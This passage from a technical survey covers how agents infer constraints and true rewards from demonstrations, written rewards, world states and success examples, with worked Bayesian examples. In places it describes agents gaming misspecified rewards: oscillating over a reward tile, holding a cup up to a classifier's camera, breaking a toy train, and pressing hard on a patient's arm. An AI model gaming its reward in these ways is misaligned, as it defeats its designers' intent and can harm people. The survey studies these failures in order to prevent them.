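To address this, Hugessen and colleagues propose that the learner treat the learned term as a cost in the new environment and find a new multiplier for it there. When the student is late for the exam, the multiplier would rise until the robot stopped crossing the lawn. Yue and colleagues kept the correction at its original size, so their results do not count against this proposal.

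The proposal requires the learned term to be positive on what is forbidden and zero on what is allowed. A correction that added 1.1 to the pond path would explain the same walks, but it would put no cost on the lawn for a multiplier to increase. Hugessen and colleagues guard against this by keeping the learned cost positive, and close to zero where the demonstrator went. Their benchmark does not show how well this works after the environment changes.

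An agent can also be safe and useless, for example if it forbids everything except the demonstrator's own path. Yue and colleagues therefore bound how far an inferred constraint can fall short of the best safe policy in the new environment. The shortfall is at most

(2/η) × max( d² sin²θ / 2, 2ε₁/k ).

Here d is the error in the inferred cost, and θ is an angle that measures how much the transitions have changed. If only the rewards changed, θ is zero and the relevant quantity is ε₁, the shortfall under the new rewards with the old transitions. The constants η and k depend on the environment. The result assumes that the true constraints stayed the same and that every policy visits every allowed state with at least some minimum frequency. The student's campus would not meet the second condition, because a policy that always takes the pond path never visits the road.

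### Constraints shared across tasks

*Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) addresses the problem that one task covers too little of the environment. For example, a kitchen robot should not break plates whether it is making a sandwich or clearing the table. Each task has its own known reward, and all the tasks share one unknown constraint. The learner trains a policy for each task, then compares these policies with all the demonstrations together to look for a constraint that the policies break and the demonstrators respect.

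They tested this in a simulated maze of 10 by 10 cells. A robot had to learn where the walls were from demonstrations of ten tasks, each with a different goal cell on the right-hand side. The robot could pass through walls during training, so it could find them only from the shortcuts that the demonstrators did not take. From a single task, the learner marked 15 of the 64 open cells as walls, including seven of the ten goals. When the researchers learned a constraint from each task separately and averaged them, the averaged constraint still blocked six goals. The learner that used all ten tasks together recovered the maze.

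A second task helps only if breaking the constraint would increase the reward in that task. Demonstrations of someone sweeping the floor contain little information about plates. To identify a constraint completely, Kim and colleagues need as many different demonstrator policies as there are combinations of state and action. No policy can be a mixture of the others, and each must come from a task in which breaking the constraint would increase the reward. A maze with 100 cells and four moves would require 400 policies.

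Complete identification is often unnecessary, so they also consider a learner that only has to behave well on average over tasks of the same kind. The number of tasks it needs grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate constraints. Suppose there are a thousand candidates, each with a cost of at most 1 per step. By the inequality in their proof, about 2,100 tasks are enough to estimate every candidate's cost to within 0.1 per step with 95 per cent confidence. The maze needed only ten tasks, so the bound can be far higher than the number needed in practice.

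All these methods require a known reward for each task. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) drops this requirement. Its learner is given the features but not the weight each demonstrator places on them. It estimates which type of demonstrator produced each trajectory, fits weights for each type, and then forbids unvisited states one at a time, as Scobee and Sastry do. It repeats these steps until the estimates converge.

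The learner received twenty unlabeled trajectories in a 6 by 6 grid, ten from a type of demonstrator that prefers grass and ten from a type that prefers rocks. Both types avoided water. The learner correctly marked the water as forbidden, but also forbade several ordinary cells that neither type had happened to visit. Shah and colleagues attribute these errors to the demonstrations' limited coverage of the grid. The reward also has a weight for water, so a strong dislike of water in both types would explain the same trajectories without any prohibition.

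### When the stated reward is wrong

A learner that infers constraints compares the reward the demonstrator received with the reward the demonstrator could have received. If the stated reward is wrong, so is this comparison, and the learner can infer a prohibition that does not exist or miss a real one.

Suppose the student enjoys seeing the ducks on the pond, which makes that path worth 12 instead of 9. Nobody has forbidden the lawn, but the student goes round the pond on 88 per cent of walks, so ten such walks in a row are not unusual. An observer who thinks the pond path is worth 9 concludes that the lawn is off limits. If the pond path closed, the observer would expect the student to take the road, but the student would cross the lawn about 95 per cent of the time.

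Suppose the lawn is forbidden, but the observer believes it is muddy and slow, and so worth 5 instead of 10. The observer then expects the student to cross it on fewer than 2 per cent of walks, which is below the 9.5 per cent that Scobee and Sastry's threshold requires. The algorithm therefore never marks the lawn as forbidden, no matter how many walks are logged. A robot that relied on this result would start crossing the lawn as soon as it learned that the route was quick.

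Constraint inference can compensate for a stated reward that also gives points for unwanted behavior. Anwar and colleagues built a racetrack on which an agent earns 3 points each time it drives onto a golden tile. The designers want it to do laps, but it can earn more by moving back and forth over one tile. Demonstrators who did laps gave up these extra points, so the learner could infer that moving back and forth was not allowed. But a constraint cannot add a reward that the designers forgot to mention, such as the pleasure of seeing the ducks, so the learner can reproduce the student's walks only by forbidding the alternatives.

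In 2023 David Lindner and colleagues proposed a learner that does not rely on a stated reward. It treats only mixtures of the demonstrated trajectories as safe, so it does not need to know what the demonstrators were trying to achieve. Kim and colleagues object that it can only replay the demonstrations and may do very badly on a new task. If all the demonstrations went round the pond and that path closed, the learner would have no route to the lecture hall that it could treat as safe.

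## A stated reward treated as evidence: the lava and vase examples

Methods for inferring constraints assume that the stated task reward is correct, which led the observer who didn't know about the ducks to infer a ban on the lawn. An agent can instead treat the stated reward as evidence about what its author wants, as one of Armstrong's commenters proposed. It must then work out which true rewards would have led the author to write the stated one.

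*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an engineer, Alice, who programs a robot to reach a target. She expects dirt paths and lawns, so she writes a reward that favours short trips and penalises grass. She doesn't think of lava, so when the robot later encounters some, the reward gives it no reason to avoid driving straight through.

A penalty for lava would not have changed the trips on any map that Alice tried, so her tests could not have revealed that it was missing. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore assume that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour, judged by the designers' true reward, in the environments where they test them, but assume nothing about how those rewards perform elsewhere.

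### From the written reward to the true one

Let w̃ be the weights that Alice wrote and w a candidate for her true weights. Let μ(w̃) be the expected feature totals of a robot that pursues w̃ in the training environment. If w is her true reward, that robot earns w·μ(w̃), and the probability that she writes w̃ is

P(w̃|w) = exp(k w·μ(w̃)) / Z(w), where Z(w) = Σ exp(k w·μ(v)).

The sum runs over every reward v that she could have written, and k measures how reliably she picks a good one. This is the maximum-entropy choice rule again, with reward functions in place of actions. Bayes' rule then gives

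P(w|w̃) ∝ P(w̃|w) P(w),

where P(w) is the probability that the robot gave to w beforehand.

Suppose each step has a reward of −1 and the training map has two routes to the target. The direct route takes four steps, two of them on grass, and the dirt path takes six. The true weight is either 0 or −2 on a grass square and −10, 0 or 10 on a lava square. This gives six candidate reward functions, which the robot initially considers equally likely, and Alice could have written any of them. She writes −2 for grass and 0 for lava, so the robot takes the dirt path. For simplicity, we set k to 1 and assume the robot always takes the better route.

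The dirt path is worth −6 under all six candidates, so the numerator is the same for each. Only Z(w) differs. If Alice minds grass, the direct route is worth −8 and she chose well. If she doesn't, the direct route is worth −4 and she would have done better to write 0. Three of the six rewards lead to each route, so the likelihood is e⁻⁶/(3e⁻⁶ + 3e⁻⁸) = 0.29 in the first case and e⁻⁶/(3e⁻⁶ + 3e⁻⁴) = 0.04 in the second. The posterior is:

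| | Lava −10 | Lava 0 | Lava +10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grass −2 | 29.4% | 29.4% | 29.4% |
| Grass 0 | 4.0% | 4.0% | 4.0% |

The robot now assigns a probability of 88 per cent to Alice minding grass, but it has learned nothing about lava, even though her stated reward included a weight for it. If the robot trusted Alice more, say with k = 5, the probability for grass would be over 99.99 per cent, but each possible lava weight would still have a probability of one-third.

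Here Z(w) is easy to compute. In general, the robot has to solve a planning problem for every reward Alice could have written, to find out how it would have behaved under that reward. Ten weights with ten possible values each would require ten billion planning problems, and with continuous weights the sum becomes an integral. The robot can't drop Z(w), because in this example all the information about grass comes from it.

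Hadfield-Menell and colleagues try two approximations. One uses a random sample of the rewards that Alice could have written. The other sums over trajectories instead of rewards, which turns the problem into maximum-entropy IRL. The robot computes how it would behave in training under the written reward, treats that behavior as k expert demonstrations, and infers the expert's reward from them. In the example above, this second method gives exactly the same posterior.

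### Planning for the worst case

Suppose the robot now faces a map where the short route takes four steps, one of them on lava, and the dirt path takes eight. Under the written reward, the short route scores −4 and the dirt path scores −8, so the short route is better. Averaging over the posterior doesn't help, because the average weight on lava is also 0.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot draw several sets of weights from the posterior and choose the trajectory with the highest worst-case reward across them. If lava might be worth −10, the short route could be worth −14, so the robot takes the dirt path. With ten draws, there is a 98 per cent chance that at least one has lava at −10. In a preliminary comparison, the method worked much better when the robot looked for the worst weights separately at each step. Otherwise, a single draw has to contain the worst case for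 every kind of terrain at once.

Worst-case planning also depends on how the designer encodes the features. Suppose the robot has a feature for finishing without touching lava, instead of one for touching it. Weights of 10, 0 and −10 on this feature describe the same three preferences as before, but the worst case now subtracts 10 from the dirt path's reward. The dirt path then totals −18, against −4 for the path through the lava, so the robot drives through the lava. Measuring rewards relative to a reference fixes this. Of the three references that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared, the robot's feature totals in training worked best. The robot never touched lava in training, so staying off it counts as zero again and the robot takes the dirt path.

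Such a robot avoids anything unfamiliar, including things its designer would have liked. In the posterior above, lava is as likely to be worth 10 as −10, and the robot would avoid a pot of gold for the same reason. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that the robot will need to ask the designer questions. In *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), Mindermann, Shah and colleagues have the robot ask her to compare reward functions, and it picks the comparisons that should be most informative. They report that this substantially outperforms the original method in test environments. However, if Alice judges the reward functions by the behavior they produce on a map without lava, her answers can't reveal how she feels about lava.

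A designer can also write a separate reward for each environment. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) treats each of these rewards as an observation of the same true reward. If Alice wrote a second reward for the lava map and put −10 on lava, the probability that she really minds lava would rise from 33 to 99 per cent, but she would have to think of lava to write that reward.

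### The Lavaland tests

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested their method on simulated grids. The training maps were 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and lava covered 5 per cent of the test maps. In the simplest version, the robot had a lava feature that played no part in training. In another, it had two sensors that always agreed in training, but on the test maps one sensor read lava as grass and the other read it as the target. The cautious robot went to the target that both sensors agreed on, whereas a robot that took the written reward literally could head for the lava.

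In the harder versions, the robot had no feature for lava, only 50 measurements of each square. The written reward was built from examples of dirt, grass and the target, using either a linear formula fitted to the measurements or a classifier that labelled each square as one of the three. The robots that inferred a posterior avoided lava better than those that took the written reward literally. All the methods did much worse with the classifier, which could label a lava square as the target.

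The researchers measured only the share of runs that touched lava, so a robot that never moved would have had a perfect score. They also used no real designers, and instead either drew the written rewards at random or fixed them in advance. The tests therefore show that the inference and planning can work if designers behave as the model assumes, but they don't test whether real designers do.

### What an intact vase reveals

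Inverse reward design leaves the robot unsure about anything that was missing from training. The state of its environment when it starts work may resolve some of this uncertainty. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) point out in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* that people living there have usually already arranged things to suit themselves. If a vase stands intact in the middle of a room that Alice often crosses, she has probably been taking care not to break it. She may well forget to mention this preference to the robot because the room already satisfies it.

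The robot sees only the last state, s₀, of a long trajectory. To find the probability of that state under a candidate reward w, it adds up the probabilities of all the pasts that could have led there:

P(s₀|w) = Σ P(τ|w), summed over all trajectories τ that end in s₀.

Each term comes from the maximum-entropy model. The algorithm then adjusts w to make the observed state as likely as possible.

Suppose Alice has crossed the room once. She could have walked straight through the vase in four steps, or passed it on the left or the right in five. If each step has a reward of −1 and she doesn't care about the vase, the model gives 58 per cent for the straight line and 21 per cent for each way round. The robot can't tell which way round she went, so it adds the two to get a 42 per cent chance that the vase is intact. If she would never break a vase, the chance is 100 per cent. Starting from even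 odds, a robot that finds the vase intact would therefore assign a 70 per cent probability to her caring about it. If she had crossed the room ten times without caring about the vase, the chance of its being intact would be only about 0.02 per cent.

The robot then adds the inferred reward to the stated one:

w_final = w_inferred + λ w_stated.

A larger λ gives more importance to what Alice asked for, and a smaller one to keeping the room as she left it.

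Shah and colleagues tried this in small simulated rooms, where the stated reward left out part of what Alice wanted. They compared it with following the stated reward alone and with two methods that penalise side effects. One penalises any change to the features of the room, and the other penalises losing access to states that would have stayed reachable if the robot had done nothing. For each method, they tuned the trade-off between the stated reward and the other considerations.

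| Situation | Stated reward alone | Penalty for change | Penalty for lost options | Reward inferred from the room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase on the robot's route | Fails | Works | Works | Works |
| Moving toy train on the route | Fails | Fails | Works | Works |
| Apples to harvest, no stated task | Fails | Fails | Fails | Works |
| Train needs a battery, stated | Works | Partly works | Partly works | Works |
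| Train needs a battery, not stated | Fails | Fails | Fails | Works |
| Vase that Alice never walked near | Fails | Works | Works | Fails |

The penalty for change fails in the toy train example because the robot breaks the train to stop it from moving. The battery tests show the main advantage of inferring what Alice wants. Using up a battery is irreversible, so both penalties discourage it. But when the robot arrives, one battery is already missing and the train is running, which suggests that Alice was willing to use batteries to run the train.

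The last row shows the main weakness. Alice's shortest route never came near the vase, so the vase would have survived whether or not she cared about it. If the robot knows where she started, it breaks the vase. If it treats every starting point as possible, it also considers walks on which she would have had to avoid the vase, and it leaves the vase alone. This better result is lucky, because it depends on the robot not knowing where Alice started and considering walks she never took.

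The robot also has to assume how long Alice has been active. If it overestimates this, it still learns what not to break, because a vase that has stayed intact for longer is stronger evidence that she avoids breaking it. But it underestimates how much she wants apples, because gathering only two in 100 steps suggests weak interest.

Some preferences leave no evidence of this kind. We want the atmosphere to contain oxygen, but nobody arranged for it, so a robot that looks for signs of human effort would not infer that we care. Conversely, Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021) note in *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* that a room may be messy only because its owner is too busy to clean it.

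Lindner and colleagues extend the method to environments with too many possible pasts to list. Their algorithm learns to simulate backwards from the observed state, then simulates forwards from where it ends up, using the current estimate of the reward. If the vase is intact in the backward simulations but broken in the forward ones, the algorithm raises the reward for intact vases.

They tested it on simulated robots, including a two-legged runner called a half-cheetah. From a single state of an expert running forwards, the algorithm learned a policy that scored 4,591 on average, compared with 13,236 for the expert. A much simpler method, which rewards the robot for resembling the observed state, scored 6,466. For running backwards, the algorithm scored 5,730 and the simpler method 12,443. The simulated pasts mattered more for other skills, such as balancing on the front leg. The full algorithm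 learned this fairly well from one state, while the simpler method's attempts did not resemble the original at all. These experiments tested imitation, without any stated reward to combine with the inferred one.

### When the two sources conflict

Adding the two rewards is crude, because a reward inferred from the room generally favours leaving things as they are, while Alice presumably gives the robot a task because she wants something to change. Shah and colleagues suggest separating Alice's task, such as walking to a door, from the conditions she respected on the way, such as not breaking vases. The robot would then add only those conditions to its own task. *Multi Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Common Sense Reward* (2024) makes a similar split, using demonstrations of several tasks to learn a "common-sense" reward they share.

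This doesn't help if the sources disagree about the task itself. *Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) gives the example of Alice, who says she wants avocado toast but nearly always chooses cake. She may be trying to impress her friends, or she may want to eat healthily and keep giving in to temptation. If a robot infers one reward from her words and another from her choices, at least one must be wrong, but the robot doesn't know which.

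The usual Bayesian approach is to multiply the likelihoods, which can go badly wrong here. Suppose one method gives 98.99 per cent to toast, 0.01 per cent to cake and 1 per cent to pasta, and the other gives the same figures with toast and cake swapped. With equal prior probabilities, multiplying and rescaling gives each of the three about one-third, with pasta slightly ahead even though both methods gave it only 1 per cent.

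Krasheninnikov and colleagues propose working with behaviour instead. The robot simulates pursuing the first reward in some trajectories and the second in others, and mixes the trajectories in a random proportion. It then runs maximum-entropy IRL on the mixture, as if one person had produced all of them. Repeating this with different proportions gives a distribution over rewards. They prove that by following any reward in the distribution, the robot does at least as well, by the true reward, as it would by following the worse of the two original rewards. As with feature matching, the guarantee holds only if the true reward is linear in the known features.

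The guarantee still allows some strange rewards. In one example, Alice says she wants the shortest flight but usually books the cheapest. She can choose between 1 dollar and nine hours, 2 dollars and five hours, 6 dollars and two hours, and 9 dollars and one hour. An even mixture of the first and last flights costs 5 dollars and takes five hours on average. Dollars and hours add up to 10 for each of those two flights, but only to 7 and 8 for the middle flights. To reproduce the mixture with one weight on dollars and one on hours, the robot must therefore make both weights positive, as if Alice preferred more expensive and longer flights. Krasheninnikov and colleagues would like the distribution to include trade-offs that favour the middle flights, but they acknowledge that this method doesn't ensure it when the sources conflict on more than one feature.

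A variant also includes rewards that take each weight from either source. It behaves differently from the basic method in a simulated kitchen where the robot can turn flour into pasta, or into dough and then cake or toast. One source strongly favours cake, the other strongly favours toast, and both mildly favour pasta. With either method, the robot avoids actions that would reduce what it could later earn under any likely reward. With the basic method it makes dough, which is useful for both cake and toast but rules out pasta. With the variant it keeps the flour, since both sources might be wrong about their favourite. A robot that adds the rewards makes cake or toast immediately. The basic method makes sense if the sources are reliable wherever they agree, and the variant if each weight may be wrong independently.

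### How the designer really chose

Inverse reward design relies on a model of how Alice wrote the reward rather than on the written reward being correct, so the robot has to know what she tested. If it wrongly believes that she also tried her reward on the map with lava, her weight of 0 looks like a deliberate choice, and the probability that lava is worth −10 falls from 33 per cent to about 0.25 per cent. Ten draws from this posterior would probably not include −10, and the robot would drive into the lava.

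The robot also has to know which rewards she could have written. If her software offered only rewards that penalise grass, her −2 is no evidence about grass, and the robot should stay at 50 per cent instead of moving to 88. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) studies mistakes about which options a person had. In its example, a shopper notices only the expensive peanuts with flashy packaging. A robot that assumes the shopper also saw a cheaper and larger pack infers that the shopper likes flashy packaging and high prices.

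Simulations covered five kinds of error a robot can make about a person's options, using demonstrations rather than written rewards. The median loss was zero for every kind, since the robot often chose the same plan it would have chosen without the error. The worst losses occurred when the robot believed the person had a better option than any of their real ones and also overlooked some of the real ones. These losses were about ten times as large as the largest in the two most similar cases. In the extreme, the robot mistakes the person's choice for the worst one available and infers the opposite of the true reward.

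Some designers now leave a more complete record. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares systems in which a language model writes several reward functions, trains a policy on each, and revises the most successful one. In one round of Eureka, the model wrote eight rewards for pressing a button. The best led to success in 89 per cent of attempts and the worst in none. Such a designer could give the robot the exact list of available rewards and how each performed. Z(w) would then have only eight terms, and the policies needed to compute them would already exist.

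But these systems often choose rewards by a benchmark score, which may not match what people want. In simulated walking and crawling tasks, nine of 67 learned policies earned at least 75 per cent of the benchmark's reward, and the raters found all nine unnatural. The study is small, as the raters were two of the researchers. A robot that scored well at scratching a patient's itch at one point pressed on the patient's arm with over 3,000 newtons of force, enough to cause severe pain. An agent that assumed the designer had chosen well, as judged by the true reward, would conclude that people approved of such behaviour.

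Other recent work relies less on a detailed model of the designer. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) aims to weaken the agent's learning wherever the written reward is likely to be far from the true one. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) looks for policies that still perform well when the written reward is only correlated with the true one. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) also treats the true reward as unknown, but assumes that the written reward depends on the environment only through the true one. That assumption would not hold if Alice revised her reward after watching the robot in the environment where it would work.

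Designers can also check a reward before anyone relies on it. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a measure of how closely a reward's ranking of trajectories matches a person's preferences, and warns that the measure may mislead if people's stated preferences differ from what they really believe. Alice could discover her omission this way, provided one of the trajectories crossed lava.

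## Examples of success in place of trajectories

A person can also show an agent what the world should look like once the task is done. Someone who wants a robot to put a cup on a shelf can give it photographs of cups on the shelf, without writing a reward or guiding the robot's arm. The person doesn't have to know how the robot could do the task. Eysenbach, Levine and Salakhutdinov (2021), in *Replacing Rewards with Examples*, point out that the user may create the examples with two arms when the robot has only one, or may find pictures of success on the internet.

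A photograph of the outcome contains no actions, so the robot has to work out for itself how to reach that outcome. Whether this is an advantage depends on how well the person would have demonstrated the task.

### A policy that takes the goal as an input

In goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, the policy π(a|s,g) takes a goal g as well as the state s. One policy can then put the cup at either end of the shelf, depending on g. The idea goes back to a 1993 paper by Leslie Kaelbling. The reward is usually 1 when the next state satisfies the goal and 0 otherwise, so an agent that arrives after h steps gets a total of βʰ, which is highest for the quickest route.

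The designer decides which properties of the state count towards the goal. In *Direction-Conditioned Policies for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, a known function extracts the robot's position or the object's position from the full state, and the agent succeeds if that position lies in the goal region. Side effects, such as knocking over other objects on the way, do not affect the reward.

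This reward is hard to learn from because every attempt that misses the goal earns the same amount. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski et al., 2017) illustrates this with a row of n bits that the agent must change into a target pattern by flipping one bit at a time. With 40 bits there are about a trillion patterns, so an agent that starts by flipping bits at random will almost never reach the target.

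They solve this by relabelling failed attempts. They compare it to a hockey player who shoots to the right of the net and learns that the shot would have scored if the net had been further right. If the agent aims for g and ends in the state s′, the algorithm stores the attempt once with the goal g and once with a goal that s′ satisfies, so the second copy contains a success. Relabelling is valid because the goal affects which actions the agent chooses but not what those actions do. A standard algorithm solved the puzzle only up to 13 bits, but with relabelling it solved the 50-bit version. The researchers also trained a simulated robot arm to push, slide and lift objects, and the learned policies worked on a physical robot.

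Relabelling is still standard. *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (2026) identifies two assumptions behind the method: each goal has a yes-or-no reward, and a known function gives the goal that each state achieves. The second assumption is a problem when the examples of success are photographs. "The cup is on the shelf" is true of many images with different lighting, cup positions and other objects on the shelf, and nobody has written a function that recognises them all.

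### Why a fixed classifier gets exploited

An agent can learn a reward function from examples. The common approach, described in *Boosting Reinforcement Learning and Planning with Demonstrations* (Mu and Su, 2023), is to train a classifier to tell images of success from images of failed attempts and use its output as the reward.

Suppose the images of failure come from a robot that moves at random and never lifts the cup. The cup is then high up only in the images of success, so a classifier that measures only the cup's height would fit the training data perfectly. But reinforcement learning searches for the states that score highest, and a robot trained on this reward may hold the cup up in front of the camera and never put it down. More images from the random robot would not help much, since it hardly ever produces this kind of failure.

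Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Inverse Control with Events*, therefore keep retraining the classifier on the agent's own behaviour. Their method, VICE, repeats three steps:

1. The agent acts under its current policy.
2. The classifier learns to distinguish the success examples from the states the agent has just visited.
3. The agent updates its policy to obtain a higher score from the new classifier.

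Once the robot starts holding the cup up to the camera, those images become negative examples and their score falls. The method adapts adversarial IRL, with success examples in place of the demonstrator's transitions. The classifier has the form

D(s,a) = p(s,a) / (p(s,a) + π(a|s)),

where p is the part it learns. The agent's reward is log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to log p(s,a) − log π(a|s). The first term favours states and actions that resemble success, and the second favours varied behaviour, as in the maximum-entropy model.

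The photographs also leave open when, and for how long, the cup should be on the shelf. Fu and colleagues treat success as an event that occurs with some probability at each step, and have the user choose whether it should happen at every step, at a particular time, or at least once. In their framework, ordinary IRL assumes the event happens at every step of the demonstration, which is why it needs whole trajectories. If once is enough, the probability of success after taking action a in state s is

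P(s,a) = p(e=1|s,a) + p(e=0|s,a) E[P(s′)],

where e = 1 means that the event happens now, and P(s′) is the probability of success from the next state. If there is a 20 per cent chance of success now and a 50 per cent chance later, the total is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 60 per cent. Under this choice the robot has done its job even if the cup rolls off the shelf a moment later.

Fu and colleagues tested VICE on three simulated tasks. The table shows the final distance from the goal, averaged over five runs, when the aim was to succeed at least once. The last column gives the results for an agent that received a true reward of 1 in the goal region and 0 elsewhere.

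| Task | Success examples | Fixed classifier | VICE | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move through a maze, from images | 1,000 | 0.37 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| Crawl to a point on four legs | 500 | 3.93 | 0.62 | 1.01 |
| Push an object, from images | 10,000 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

The crawling robot started 3 metres from its goal and, with the fixed classifier, ended up further away on average. VICE even did better than the true reward on the last two tasks. Fu and colleagues attribute this to the learned probabilities, which guide the agent towards the goal, whereas the true reward is 0 until it arrives. However, the crawling results varied widely between runs, so VICE's advantage over the true reward is uncertain on that task.

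### Learning the probability of future success

VICE learns a reward and then trains a policy on it. Eysenbach and colleagues skip the reward and directly learn how likely each action is to lead to success. They train a classifier C so that C/(1 − C) is the probability of being in a successful state at a random future step, with nearer steps more likely. It satisfies the recursive equation

C(s,a)/(1 − C(s,a)) = (1 − β) p(e=1|s) + β E[ C(s′,a′)/(1 − C(s′,a′)) ],

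where p(e=1|s) is the probability that state s solves the task, and a′ is the action the policy takes in the next state s′. This has the same form as the equation for Q in ordinary reinforcement learning, with (1 − β) p(e=1|s) as the reward.

If β = 0.9 and the cup stays on the shelf once it gets there, the ratio C/(1 − C) on the shelf is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1. One step earlier it is 0.9, and ten steps earlier it is 0.35. The robot can therefore tell from the classifier which actions bring the cup closer to the shelf, long before the cup gets there.

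The robot has no access to p(e=1|s), but it can train the classifier without it. Success examples are labeled 1, and the robot's own transitions are labeled βw/(1 + βw), where w is the classifier's current ratio at the next step. For the step that puts the cup on the shelf, w is 1, so the label is 0.47, which corresponds to the ratio of 0.9 above.

However, success examples alone do not determine p(e=1|s), because the robot also needs to know how often the person was in each state. Eysenbach and colleagues use the example of a person who usually puts things away on a shelf at eye level, while the robot mostly moves around near the floor. Suppose 80 of 100 photographs show the upper shelf and 20 show the lower one. The person may have used the upper shelf four times as often, with equal success at both. But if the robot spent 10 per cent of its time at the upper shelf and 40 per cent at the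 lower one, and assumes that the person did the same, it will infer that the upper shelf is (80/10)/(20/40) = 16 times as likely to count as success.

They also consider a robot that plans for the worst-case assumption about the person's habits. This robot should try to reach all kinds of success examples, roughly in proportion to how often they appear, so that it still succeeds if some are mislabelled. It would use both shelves even if one were harder to reach.

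The main experiments covered seven simulated manipulation tasks with 200 success examples each. The method outperformed the alternatives, including VICE, on all seven tasks, and was the only one to make progress on hammering a nail and picking an object from a bin. In a separate test with images, it learned to reach for objects whose size changed from one attempt to the next. The robot could never reproduce any of the example images exactly, so it must have learned something more general than matching them. But all the methods struggled with image versions of the harder tasks. The method also failed when given full expert trajectories, understandably, since it would treat every state along the way as a success.

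### Learning from a single goal

With only one success example, Eysenbach and colleagues' problem becomes ordinary goal-conditioned reinforcement learning. Until recently, researchers thought this needed extra help, such as easier goals to practise on. Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2024), in *A Single Goal is All You Need*, gave simulated robots one observation of the desired outcome, such as a block in the left-hand bin, with no rewards, demonstrations or easier goals.

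The algorithm, contrastive reinforcement learning, learns a vector φ(s,a) for each state and action and a vector ψ(g) for each goal. It trains these vectors so that the product φ(s,a)·ψ(g) is large when g came later in the same trajectory and small when g came from a different trajectory. The product indicates how likely an action is to lead to the goal. The robot aims for the same difficult goal on every attempt.

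Random actions solved none of the three robot-arm tasks in 600,000 episodes. The contrastive learner first put a lid on a box after an average of 3,197 attempts, a block in the bin after 9,329 and a peg in a hole after 15,895. It did better than a version that practised on a range of goals chosen by people.

This is puzzling, because the robot makes thousands of attempts before it has a success to learn from. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows that the policy in effect maximises the discounted sum of ψ(s)·ψ(g), which measures how similar each state is to the goal in the learned representation. The proof assumes that φ(s,a) has come to match the average ψ of the states that follow. At first, nearly every state is similar to the goal in this representation. As the robot visits states without finding the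 goal, training makes them less similar to it, so the robot moves on to others. After the first success, the states along the successful path become more similar to the goal, and the robot returns to them. The algorithm thus creates its own rewards for the states on the way to the goal, without using the person's preferences about them.

Deeper networks have also helped. Most reinforcement learning uses networks with two to five layers. *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* (Wang and Bortkiewicz, 2025) used up to 1,024 layers and improved the performance of contrastive learning by a factor of 2 to 50 on simulated movement and manipulation tasks, again without rewards or demonstrations.

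*Improving Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning via Selective Reward Stimulation* (2026) still describes rare rewards as a central problem and more informative rewards as hard to design. It is also unclear how much a better representation of the goal helps an agent reach it. According to *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), earlier comparisons changed both the representation and the method for learning it, so they could not separate the two effects.

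None of these improvements gives the robot more information about how the person wants it to reach the goal. When Liu and colleagues repeated the bin task with different random seeds, one robot learned to push the block against the wall and flick it into the other bin, while another learned to pick it up and drop it in gently. Both methods reached the goal, but if the block had been a full cup of coffee, the person would presumably have cared which one the robot used.

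### When photographs and trajectories disagree

Suppose the robot has to carry a full cup of coffee to the shelf, and an open laptop is in the way. Carrying the cup over the laptop takes four steps, and going round takes six. The person's true reward is −1 for each step and −10 for carrying coffee over the laptop. The person demonstrates the task ten times with a joystick and always goes round, but stops halfway for three steps to rest a tired hand.

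| Route | Steps | True reward | Discounted reward for reaching the shelf (β = 0.9) | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over the laptop | 4 | −14 | 0.66 | 0 |
| Over the laptop, with a rest | 7 | −17 | 0.48 | 0 |
| Round the laptop | 6 | −6 | 0.53 | 0 |
| Round the laptop, with a rest | 9 | −9 | 0.39 | 10 |

Suppose two robots learn to put a cup on a shelf, and neither takes the best route. The one that learns only from photographs of the cup on the shelf passes straight over a laptop. The one that copies demonstration trajectories goes around the laptop, but it also stops for three steps because the demonstrator paused to rest a tired arm.

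The two sources lead to different reward functions. If a learner knows that each step has a reward of -1 and assumes that the person acts perfectly, it will infer from the trajectories that crossing the laptop carries a penalty of at least 2 and that the rest is worth at least 3. The photographs support neither conclusion, because the final scene is the same for all four routes. The conclusion about the laptop is correct, but the one about the rest is a mistake that the learner would avoid by using the photographs.

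More photographs of success would not change this. If a spill left visible coffee on the laptop, a classifier could learn from photographs that such scenes are failures, but a robot trained with VICE would have to spill coffee to produce those photographs. Even then, it would cross the laptop unless the risk of a spill were above 19 per cent, because going round reduces the discounted reward by that much. The classifier measures only the chance of failing the task, so it doesn't reflect how much worse a ruined laptop is than a cup that never arrives.

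The intact laptop in the photographs might be evidence that the person was careful, like the vase in the middle of Alice's room, but only if someone carried the cup past it. People can also produce success examples by arranging the scene by hand, which Eysenbach and colleagues see as an advantage, and then the laptop's condition is no evidence about the right route. A learner could also take the task as known from the photographs and infer prohibitions from the trajectories. It would then have to avoid concluding that continuing without a rest is forbidden.

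### Using goals and trajectories together

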